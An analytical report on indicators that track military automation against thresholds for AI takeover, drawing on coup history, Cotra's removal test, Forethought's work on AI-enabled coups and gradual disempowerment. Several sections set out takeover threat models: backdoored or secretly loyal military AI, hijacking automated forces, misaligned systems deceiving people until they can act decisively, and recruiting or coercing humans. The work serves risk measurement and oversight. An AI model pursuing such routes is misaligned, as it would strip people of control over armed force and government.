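# Indicators for tracking military automation against AI takeover thresholds

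## Why the degree of military automation matters for AI takeover

Military automation is the transfer of work in armed forces from people to machines. It includes weapons that pick their own targets, which get most of the attention, as well as scheduling repairs, moving fuel, sorting satellite images and filling shells. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the will of the people they were built to serve.

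To rule a country against its people's will, an AI or a person has to command armed force, or at least keep others from using it. So far, armed force has depended on people such as soldiers, mechanics, military lawyers and munitions workers, who can refuse an order, report it or stop work. Automating one of these jobs removes that worker's chance to object, unless someone deliberately designs a substitute.

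### The argument from soldiers' cooperation

Most of the detailed writing on this point concerns a related danger, the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes a state with the help of AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people: soldiers supply the force, civil servants run the administration, and a workforce pays for both. Nobody can stage a coup today without persuading some soldiers to join, and in mature democracies soldiers mostly refuse. Machines that fully replaced soldiers would remove the need for their cooperation. Some rulers may want such machines for that reason. War Room (2024), a publication of the US Army War College, lists lower dependence on soldiers who might one day challenge the regime as one attraction of autonomous systems for totalitarian governments.

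South Korea provides an unusually well-documented case of military personnel resisting orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) lists the officers who resisted. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the troops' helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused three times because nobody would give him a clear purpose for the flight, and the helicopters arrived 40 minutes late. Another colonel, ordered to remove lawmakers from the building, told his men not to cross the bridge leading to it. All seven members of a military legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were unlawful, and the corps sent no troops, though other corps did. Others resisted less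 formally. Soldiers on their way to take the servers stopped at a convenience store to eat instant noodles, according to The Korea Times (2024), and a brigade commander kept the live ammunition himself, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). At 01:02 the Assembly called for an end to martial law.

Each of those people did a different job: airspace clearance, troop movement, legal review, search and seizure, or ammunition. An automated clearance system that passed any flight with valid military credentials would not have delayed the helicopters, but the lawyers and the brigade commander would still have been in their roles. Automation removes human checks one function at a time, so it makes sense to count how many functions have been automated.

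Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* credits the lawmakers and citizens who barricaded the entrances with blocking the troops, so saying that reluctant soldiers decided the outcome would overstate their role. The evidence for some of the refusals is also the word of men who had a reason to distance themselves. The special forces chief described his own defiance three days later on an opposition lawmaker's YouTube channel, as reported in Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Others cooperated in part. The national police chief would not arrest lawmakers, but he sent police to the Assembly, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to twelve years in prison. The same court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and both he and the prosecution appealed.

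Older cases are also mixed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that five incoming American missiles on his screen were a false alarm and, against procedure, did not pass the warning up. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat this as useful disobedience and ask whether a military AI system could leave room for it. At My Lai in 1968, according to War on the Rocks, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed several times to interrupt a massacre that other American soldiers were carrying out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names refusal, empathy and fatigue as natural brakes on violence, but they sometimes fail.

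Human refusal is a probabilistic check on unlawful operations. Suppose, for illustration, that such an operation has to pass through 20 functions with people in them, and that in each there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody balks badly enough to stop it. If those chances are independent, the probability that nobody stops it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the operation has a 64 per cent chance of failing. Automating ten of the functions lowers that chance to 40 per cent, and automating eight more, leaving two, lowers it to about 10 per cent. Each function removed lowers the chance of failure by slightly more than the one before. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, since people can embolden or frighten one another, and in practice some functions matter far more than others.

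### From coups to takeover

The argument about people refusing a general's orders in a coup needs some adjustment for an AI takeover, where they would be refusing to obey AI systems or to keep those systems supplied.

First, an AI could seize control of a heavily automated force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several routes, including backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyber-attacks that give the attacker control of the weapons as well as disabling them for their owner. The attackers in these cases are human, but an AI could use the same routes. A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought points out that plotters might succeed with the help of AI systems that were deceiving them, and then lose power to those systems. An attacker would not need to control the whole force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the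 plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

Second, stolen weapons need upkeep. Drones that depend on human mechanics and human-made ammunition would serve a hostile AI only until the spares ran out or the mechanics walked off, so measures of military automation should cover factories and repair depots as well as weapons. Needing people usually goes with being answerable to them, but for an AI it might not. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee consider a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee hopes people would not put up with it. Colonel Kim could hold up the helicopters because he was in a position to ask what they were for, but a worker who cannot tell what a task is for, or cannot afford to stop, is a much weaker check.

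Building military systems to refuse some orders is a poor safeguard against an AI that has gained control of the software containing the refusal, though it seems a good one against a corrupt general. Forethought wants autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal. It notes that today's systems follow instructions and leave questions of legality to their operators.

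The check can be lost without anyone intending it. Fujimoto and Benz expect commanders to conclude, one purchase at a time, that faster and possibly cheaper machines should replace human operators, until not buying them looks irresponsible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes AI as being invited into decisions about war, but is more sceptical about the pressure to automate. It suggests that firms selling the remedy may be exaggerating the threats, and that the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality. The strength of the pressure matters a great deal for forecasting automation but less for measuring it, because indicators have to register the change whatever drives it.

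### The terms

A military function is a job that an armed force must do, such as finding targets, repairing aircraft or making shells. Armed forces are bringing AI into a wide range of these functions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) lists predictive maintenance, logistics, disaster relief, nuclear command and control, and target recognition.

An indicator is a quantity that analysts can observe repeatedly and use as a proxy for something nobody can observe directly. For example, no ministry publishes a figure for how much its military depends on people, but ministries do publish headcounts, budgets and repair hours. A threshold is the value beyond which an analyst judges the danger to be of a different order. Careful analysts may set it anywhere from a few battalions' worth of autonomous weapons to an AI economy that needs no human labour.

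"Uncrewed" and "autonomous" are the two terms most often confused. An uncrewed system has nobody aboard, but a pilot may be steering it remotely the whole time. An autonomous weapon system, in the US definition, can select and engage targets once activated without further action by an operator. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that Ukraine's front lines had tens of thousands of drones, most of them under remote control. Counting those drones would have measured the use of uncrewed systems but revealed very little about how many were autonomous. Under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, but a vehicle that only navigates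 by itself is not one.

Analysts usually grade human control in three steps, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American version:

- Human in the loop: the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- Human on the loop: the weapon can act by itself, but an operator monitors it and can halt an engagement.
- Human out of the loop: once somebody has activated the weapon, nobody has a further part in its choice of targets.

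The same steps apply to other functions. A supply program may propose orders for a clerk to approve, place them unless the clerk intervenes, or place them without a clerk. European Security & Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) warns that descriptions of the three steps vary by source, so two counts of "human in the loop" systems may not be comparable. A person in the loop can also have little real control. People who only monitor a machine tend to lose track of the situation, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) raises the possibility that time pressure makes their oversight more formal than meaningful.

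### Capability, permission and reliance

Public debate about military AI tends to conflate capability, permission and reliance. Capability is what a system can do. Permission is what law, policy and orders allow it to do. Reliance is how much the force would lose if people had to do the system's job instead.

Warship air defence shows that capability, permission and reliance can differ widely. Large modern warships carry a last-ditch weapon that detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that its makers designed it to respond faster than humans can. Countries have had the capability for automated air and missile defence since at least the 1980s. Permission is conditional, since the crew must switch the automated mode on, and the ICRC notes that an operator can cancel or suspend an attack. On reliance, Scharre told Rodriguez that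 forces had not widely used the automated modes in conflict during those decades.

The gun's automatic mode is rarely used because few missiles arrive, but if a dozen came at once from several directions, the crew could not do the job by hand. Scoring this function by capability would imply that machines took it over some forty years ago, while scoring it by use would imply that they hardly have, and neither is quite right. Reliance depends on what would happen in the situation the system is meant for, so records of peacetime use will understate it. The ship also still needs its crew for nearly everything else.

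By contrast, some people underestimate how much autonomy policy permits. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Scharre similarly observes that senior American officers speak of keeping humans in the loop, although official policy does not require it. Practice has so far been more restrictive than the rules. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time. This restraint is a habit, so militaries could abandon it without announcing a change.

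Reliance matters most for takeover risk because it determines whether people could still stop the work by withdrawing from it. It is also the hardest of the three to observe and usually the last to change.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the thing it tracks, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. For the number of houses, building permits are a leading indicator and the census is a lagging one. In military automation, research budgets, contracts and changes in permission tend to lead, while numbers of weapons in service, cuts in personnel and accident reports tend to lag. A single document can contain both kinds of indicator. For example, Congress has required the US Department of Defense to report every year through 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and approval normally comes before deployment.

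Lagging indicators are more reliable, since a weapon in service already exists while a budget line only shows what is planned, but they may arrive too late to be useful. Fujimoto and Benz worry that human control will shrink in steps too small to notice until authority has been lost, and they suggest using time-series forecasting methods to detect the decline early. Automation may also be hard to reverse. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaders who have programmed their red lines into fleets of drones find that loosening those red lines is difficult in practice and looks weak to their own voters. The scenario is speculative, but the political problem is familiar.

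Leading indicators can mislead when the people reporting them have reasons to distort them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. The signs were reasonable, but superiors judged KGB officers on how much they reported, so the officers reported a great deal. Scharre told Rodriguez that the data was bogus. Reports of military automation are prone to similar distortion, because contractors gain by exaggerating what their products can do and governments may gain by exaggerating or concealing it. A leading indicator, such as contracts signed this year, is most useful when a lagging one, such as deliveries three years later, confirms it.

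An analyst first chooses the threshold, before seeing the readings, because it is tempting to set it just beyond them. The analyst then measures automation function by function, across weapons, budgets, factories, maintenance, networks and policy, and widens the range around each reading to allow for missing data, much of it secret. The analyst can estimate how much easier a takeover has become only after completing these steps.

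## Choosing the danger threshold

On some forecasts, the lowest proposed danger threshold would be crossed half a century before the highest. The choice of threshold also determines what data an analyst has to collect. A threshold set in battalions of autonomous weapons requires data on units and commands, while one set in human labour requires data on mechanics and miners.

### The removal test

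The removal test asks how much output a function would lose if every person working in it disappeared. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, built three milestones on it in a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She starts with farming. Combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but if nobody could do any farm work they would stand in the fields and everyone would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000. The loss from removing people is still 100 per cent, and she thinks that holds for every major sector of the economy. Her milestones mark the stages by which it could shrink:

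- Adequacy: for the first time, removing the people costs less than 100 per cent of output. The machines limp along unaided.
- Parity: for the first time, removing the AI systems would cost more output than removing the people.
- Supremacy: for the first time, removing the people would raise output. Chess is already like this, because a human partner adds nothing to a computer.

Let H be the share of output lost without people and A the share lost without AI. Adequacy means H is below 1, parity means A exceeds H, and supremacy means H is below 0. The two losses need not add up to 1, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra also uses a stricter threshold for AI research, which she places somewhat beyond parity. She considers a company's research fully automated if firing all its technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 per cent, a figure she calls arbitrary.

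The milestones transfer easily to a military function such as filling artillery shells. The figures below are assumptions for a plant that fills 1,000 shells a day when people and AI work together.

| Stage | Shells a day without people | H | Shells a day without AI | A | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 900 | 10% | None |
| 2 | 50 | 95% | 600 | 40% | Adequacy |
| 3 | 500 | 50% | 300 | 70% | Parity |
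| 4 | 800 | 20% | 200 | 80% | The 25 per cent line |
| 5 | 1,050 | −5% | 150 | 85% | Supremacy |

Parity is a poor warning sign of takeover risk. A targeting cell that would lose 99 per cent of its output without AI and 98 per cent without its analysts has passed parity, yet the analysts could still stop nearly all of the work by walking out. Parity compares H, which measures that leverage, with A, which mostly measures how badly the force would suffer in a software failure.

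H also depends on how long the people stay away. An air-defence battery left in automatic mode might lose none of its output in the first hour, half within a week as faults piled up, and all of it once it ran out of missiles (assumed figures again). Seizing a capital takes hours or days and holding a country takes years, so an analyst needs to measure H over at least two periods, one of a few days and one of a year or more.

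H can't be measured directly, because nobody can remove all the people from an army as an experiment. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research to be hard to spot for a similar reason, since no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just do it. The nearest substitutes for the experiment are strikes, evacuations and unstaffed factory shifts. All of them probably understate H, because a few people usually stay behind to do the work that machines can't.

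Cotra places the fully automated military very late, when AI reaches supremacy in what she calls AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, power stations and everything else that goes into making and running AI. She reasons that AI systems able to outdo people across such a wide range of physical work would also outdo them at any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, including blowing things up. By then every country would rely wholly on its automated forces, and she thinks takeover would be trivial. This point is a useful upper bound for the danger threshold, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

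### Counting the people AI still needs

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) applies the removal test to the whole world. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. In her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra explains that this would require robots to keep the power on and maintain buildings, and eventually mines for high-purity quartz, plants to turn the quartz into chips, and new power stations to power the chips. Capability alone would not be enough. If people were still building and repairing power plants when they died, AI systems that could in principle do that work might not get robots in place before the grid failed.

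Self-sufficiency is directly tied to extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone while they still needed human labour would destroy themselves too. It is less closely tied to takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical jobs for them.

For that reason, her more practical proposal, made in her debate with Timothy B. Lee, is to count how many people AI systems need and track how fast that number falls. In Cotra and Lee, she guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. She would like somebody to map the whole chain of production, recording what people and machines each do.

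She cares how many people the AI would need because, once that number drops to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 10,000 would knowingly work for an AI that was seizing power. A country with 50 million adults would then supply 5,000 recruits. That is more than enough if the AI needs 1,000 workers, but only 0.5% of the total if it needs a million. It would have to deceive, pay or frighten the rest, and keep doing so. The real fraction of willing people is unknown, and recruits would also need the right skills, unless the AI could talk them through the work.

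An analyst can make the same count for an armed force by finding the smallest group whose departure would stop the force from operating within a set time. This group may be far smaller than the total payroll, since it would include mechanics with rare qualifications but not members of a parade band.

### The last one per cent

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

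Much of the gap comes from the last part of each task. Lee argues that a robot can often do 99 per cent of a task but a person has to be on site for the rest, so a mine in Chile would need somebody in Chile. Across all the mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces, he thinks this would take far more than thousands of people, though he does not know whether it is millions or hundreds of millions. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and progress from there to 99.99 per cent proved very hard to predict.

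Lee is equally doubtful about repairs. A humanoid robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is not worth buying, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small robots that delivered lunches on a university campus and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that reliability and the cost of upkeep are part of the reason. He would allow 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable copies. He also doubts that manuals contain what workers know. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the textbooks.

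Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She argues that these robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, so better software could be put to use quickly. She expects companies that stand to profit from automating chip plants to train AI systems on what technicians know, and says more general systems could work much of it out by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent systems might skip robots and develop small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee agrees that AI companies will push hard to automate chip production, but wonders whether routine labour is what holds it back.

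Lee's point about the last one per cent of a job matters more for measurement than his dates. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire somebody for the remainder and then expand. A munitions firm that cut labour per shell by 99 per cent and made a hundred times as many shells would employ as many people as before. It would count as 99 per cent automated in a survey of tasks, but the removal test would still give a loss of 100 per cent, because nothing would leave the factory without those people. Any indicator based on the share of tasks automated will therefore greatly overstate the loss of human leverage.

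Lee and Cotra agree on some evidence that would change their forecasts. Lee would shorten his if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots grew quickly, even if their hands were clumsy. Cotra would lengthen hers if automation stopped spreading through chip and power production. Their disagreement is about self-sufficiency, though, which an AI would not need in order to start giving orders.

### How much force is enough

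Coups have succeeded with very few people. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. It concludes that automating only a fraction of a military could create a serious risk.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* how a minority of an army can win a coup. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make everyone expect them to win. They take the radio station and announce that the generals are with them, and the claim becomes believable when nobody contradicts it. A third of an army cannot beat the other two thirds if those two thirds know they are united, but a tenth may be enough if nobody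 is sure what anyone else thinks. Davidson applies this to machines as well, arguing that a plotter could win if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Engineers might well regard standing down when orders conflict as a safety feature. In Davidson's example it is what lets the plotter win.

Much of this applies to AI takeover as well as human coups. Like human plotters, an AI could keep most of an army out of the fight by disabling equipment or misleading commanders. Forethought imagines officers hacking an AI adviser that most of the military consults, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. Copies of a single AI model might also coordinate more easily than human plotters, since they would have less reason to doubt one another.

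Other parts of the analogy fail. Soldiers who give in to a new general expect to go on living under him, and fewer would give in to a machine that openly declared itself ruler, so an AI would probably need a human leader to act through. Davidson's example is a president who wrongly believes that his robot army is loyal to him. Coup leaders also inherit a population that keeps working, and they can lose power when it turns against them. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread, though he adds that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. Finally, the successful cases come mostly from fragile states. That ten soldiers took Ghana in 1981 is very weak evidence about what it would take to seize a large democracy, let alone to control several countries at once.

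Forethought's threshold, expressed as a number, applies to the forces in one place rather than the whole army. Suppose, for illustration, that autonomous units do the work of 6,000 soldiers in an army of 200,000, or 3 per cent. If units doing the work of 4,000 soldiers guard the capital beside 4,000 human soldiers, half of the force there could act without anybody's consent. The national figure would not show this. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy such systems from several suppliers. The matching indicator is the largest autonomous force that one person can direct or that runs on one supplier's software, compared with the crewed forces that could reach it in time.

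### Losing control without a decisive event

All of these thresholds assume that a person or an AI tries to seize power at a particular moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such attempt. It holds that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Oil-rich states, which can fund themselves with little taxation, already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

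In their account, security forces restrain a government because they can refuse its orders, and because they may overthrow it or let others do so if it badly mistreats the population they come from. Automation weakens both restraints, and competition between states pushes every government to automate. This can happen without any AI seeking power. Elections could continue while voters lost influence over the decisions that matter. Fujimoto and Benz include this process among the military AI risks they think arms control should address.

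Gradual disempowerment fits the definition of AI takeover only in its later stages, when AI systems run affairs in ways that people would reject if they still could. It is the hardest case to set a threshold for. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the role of AI in security forces, along with its role in the economy, culture and law, but they list where the tipping points are as an open research question. Without a known threshold, an analyst has to track how quickly these measures change.

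Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the slide would be so smooth. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show societies drifting towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects movements and counter-movements to form, countries to diverge, and trends to stall or reverse, possibly with serious social conflict well before the technology matures. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but answer that pressure in one area weakens resistance in another, as when firms that profit from automation use the money to influence policy.

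Jedlička's objection seems strongest early on. Strikes and mutinies work because the state needs the people who take part, and automation reduces that need. A backlash that comes while H is still close to 100 per cent has a good chance of succeeding. An indicator series should therefore record reversals, such as cancelled programmes and restored human posts, as carefully as it records advances.

### Takeover without an automated army

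Several of the best-known takeover arguments do not start with military automation. In the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies would start without bodies or weapons. They would first need property and servers that nobody would shut down, and he thinks they could get these by recruiting people through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. They would then acquire money, factories and weapons.

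Automated forces would make takeover easier in this scenario, but they are not required. Karnofsky suggests that a world slow to adopt AI could be more dangerous in many ways, because a single AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space. He concedes that being "merely virtual" would make things harder for the AI systems and that people would probably see some warning signs, though he compares these to the signs before a revolution, which often come too late. He argues that such an attack could succeed but does not say how likely it is. His scenario also relies on human allies throughout the early stages, so the number of people AI needs matters even where no weapon is autonomous.

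In the scenario AI 2027, persuasion comes before military automation. An AI company's systems cite a race with China to get people to deploy them ever more widely, and the US government places them throughout the military and among policymakers. The systems hardly need to persuade anyone, since officials already wanted to deploy them. Military indicators would rise in this scenario, but they would look the same if the AI were trustworthy.

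Other AI systems might give no sign. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 work for the possibility that misaligned systems would deceive people for a time and then act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage.

Karnofsky's list also includes biological weapons. Cotra's point about self-sufficiency limits their use, since an AI that depended on human workers would lose them if it killed everyone. But it could coerce governments by threatening to use such a weapon long before it could do without those workers, and counting drones or mechanics would not reveal that ability. Davidson told AXRP that causing complete extinction with biological weapons would be hard because defenders would also have AI, but he was discussing terrorists rather than AI systems acting for themselves.

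The remaining route is to gain superior intelligence first and build the industry afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, discussed with Rodriguez how superintelligent systems in a data centre would direct robots in construction work, perhaps after first coaching unskilled workers by phone. In Forethought's version, a small group secretly builds its own army. Of the report's four paths to a coup with military AI, only this one does not require a state to have automated its forces beforehand. Raising an army is slow and conspicuous today because it takes so many people. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that sceptics expect regulation and the time needed to build factories to slow automation, and in its review, Inference Magazine also expects slower progress than the scenario describes. If they are right, this route would leave traces for years, in civilian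 robot orders and power connections rather than defence budgets.

A low reading of military automation is evidence that it remains hard to seize an automated force, order one to attack its own citizens, or hold a country after all its soldiers have gone home. It is not evidence that the world is safe from AI takeover by other routes. A high reading makes those three routes easier and also makes persuasion and coercion more effective, since one compromised official might then hand over control of an army rather than just sign a document. Combining the routes into a single probability takes a separate calculation.

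An analyst who could track only two thresholds would do best with Forethought's local balance of forces, which bears on whether anyone could seize power, and Cotra's headcount, which bears on an AI's ability to keep it. The local balance threshold is likely to be reached first, perhaps by decades if Lee is right. Adequacy is also worth recording for each function because reaching it would differ so clearly from anything in the past. Supremacy and full self-sufficiency would come too late to be much use as warnings. The numerical cutoffs in the table are judgements, so a careful analyst would publish results for several of them.

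| Threshold | Quantity to measure | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Partial control of the force | Autonomous force under one controller, relative to forces able to intervene in time | Autonomous units under one commander or one supplier's software, against crewed units within a day's travel |
| Adequacy | H below 100 per cent over a stated period | Output during unstaffed shifts, strikes and evacuations |
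| Parity | A greater than H | Output lost in software failures, against output lost when staff are absent |
| The 25 per cent line | H below 25 per cent over a year | Output per remaining worker after large staff cuts |
| Supremacy | H below zero | Trials in which unstaffed units outperform mixed ones |
| Small human headcount | Number of people whose work AI systems cannot do without, with an alarm at a few thousand | Yearly staffing map of repair, munitions, power, chips and mining |
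| Self-sufficient AI | The same number at zero, with the AI population still able to grow | Longest period that each link in the chain has run and repaired itself unaided |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yearly change in people's influence over the security forces, with no known tipping point | Share of posts with power to refuse or delay an order that people still hold |

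## Counting the military functions that still need people

The simplest measure of how much an armed force depends on people is the percentage of its functions that have a human in the loop. It is hard to decide which functions to count and what qualifies as a human in the loop. For one invented army, reasonable choices give anything from 53 to 93 per cent.

### The list and the coding rules

American targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An armed force also has to command itself, move supplies, repair equipment, produce weapons and hold ground, which means controlling a place and the people who live there. A count limited to the six steps would miss holding ground, which anyone ruling by force has to do every day.

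Two analysts will only get comparable results if they code the functions by the same rules. A workable set is:

- Code one force in one situation, such as a brigade in combat, and record what its people do, whatever policy says they should do.
- Code a function as "in the loop" if nothing leaves it until a person has done or approved something. A repair shop where machines do 99 per cent of the work but a mechanic must sign off every aircraft is in the loop. A supply program that consults a clerk about one order in a hundred is not, because the other 99 would go out without him.
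- Mark a function "unknown" where the evidence runs out, and publish the fraction twice, once with all the unknowns in the loop and once with all of them out.
- Have two people code separately and report how often they disagreed.

A column for lethality would also be useful, because an analyst may want to count refusals to approve a strike separately from refusals to approve a supply order. *Beyond Killer Robots* classified six military uses of AI by whether they were lethal and by three degrees of automation for an opinion survey.

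The codes and percentages in this table are assumptions for an invented army.

| Function | The job | Code | Share of staff | Weight in a short crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice a possible target | On the loop | 4% | 2.5% |
| Fix | Establish what and where it is | On the loop | 1% | 2.5% |
| Track | Keep following it | Out of the loop | 1% | 2.5% |
| Target | Decide whether to attack it, and with what | In the loop | 1% | 20% |
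| Engage | Fire the weapon | In the loop | 10% | 20% |
| Assess | Check the result | On the loop | 1% | 2.5% |
| Command | Set aims and give orders | In the loop | 7% | 25% |
| Logistics | Move fuel, food and ammunition | In the loop | 25% | 5% |
| Repair | Keep equipment working | In the loop | 20% | 0% |
| Production | Make weapons and spares | In the loop | 15% | 0% |
| Holding ground | Control a place and its people | In the loop | 15% | 20% |

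Seven of the eleven functions have a human in the loop, or 64 per cent if every function counts equally. Weighting by staff raises the share to 93 per cent, because most of the army works in supply, repair, production and infantry. The crisis weights, which reflect how far a refusal in each function could stop an unlawful operation within a few days, give 90 per cent.

The choice of weights matters more when measuring change. Suppose the army lets software choose and attack targets while people only supervise. The equal-weight fraction falls from 64 to 45 per cent, the staff-weighted fraction from 93 to 82, and the crisis-weighted fraction from 90 to 50. Crisis weights suit the question of whether somebody could seize power. Repair and production should get most of the weight when the question is whether they could keep it.

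Another problem with staff weights is that a function's weight shrinks as software replaces its people, so the function counts for less in the total just as it becomes automated. Analysts who use staff weights should hold them at their base-year values.

### What happens when targeting becomes five tasks

The table's single "Target" row covers five jobs: picking candidates from the detections, confirming what each one is, estimating the harm to civilians, choosing a weapon and approving the strike. Suppose software picks the candidates, estimates the harm and chooses the weapon, while people confirm identities and approve strikes. Counting these jobs separately gives a list of 15 entries, eight of them with people in the loop, and lowers the equal-weight fraction from 64 to 53 per cent, although nothing in the army has changed.

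Splitting repair into five tasks instead, all done by mechanics, would raise the fraction to 73 per cent. A ministry that wanted to look cautious could therefore divide its repair work into more tasks.

The remedy is to set each function's weight before splitting it into tasks. If targeting keeps its one-eleventh share and each of its five tasks gets a fifth of that, the fraction is 58 per cent. This is still lower than 64 because the single row counted all of targeting as needing people, even though machines did part of it. But splitting a function can no longer move the total by more than nine points.

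The US military already divides targeting in roughly this way. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Palantir software that American forces use for intelligence and targeting. Computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone images, and analysts are responsible for checking the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, and a user chooses one and orders the strike. A researcher who coded only this last step would classify the whole process as "human in the loop".

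Some automated systems do work that nobody was doing before. Before Maven, according to an account in Breaking Defense (2024), seven-person teams working seven days a week could get through about 15 per cent of the drone footage, and the other 85 per cent was thrown away. Software that reviews all of the footage makes most of the detections, but it hasn't taken over most of anyone's job. The coding rule still works here because it depends on whether a detection can go any further without a person.

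### A person in the loop may control very little

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are harsher in *Humanwashing*, arguing that the phrase "human in the loop" lets organisations present a system in the best light without showing that the human has any effect.

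The best-known dispute concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants and recommend targets. According to The Conversation's summary of reporting by the magazine +972, one source described spending 20 seconds on each target as a "rubber stamp", and Lavender's error rate was about 10 per cent. The military replied that analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and argues that the main question is what happens after the system's initial assessment. A footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, says the claim that operators had only seconds is probably wrong, and attributes the way Lavender was used to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

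The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Both describe a human in the loop, which is a problem for measurement because the code would be the same whether analysts investigated each name or glanced at it.

Psychologists call the underlying weakness automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. People make errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss something because the machine raised no alarm.

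*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice from an automated system. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. People with a moderate knowledge of AI relied most on AI advice.

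*What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey on the same task. On the easier images, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was right. A better guide to how well a human check works is the chance of following the advice when it was wrong, which the study's statistical model estimates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

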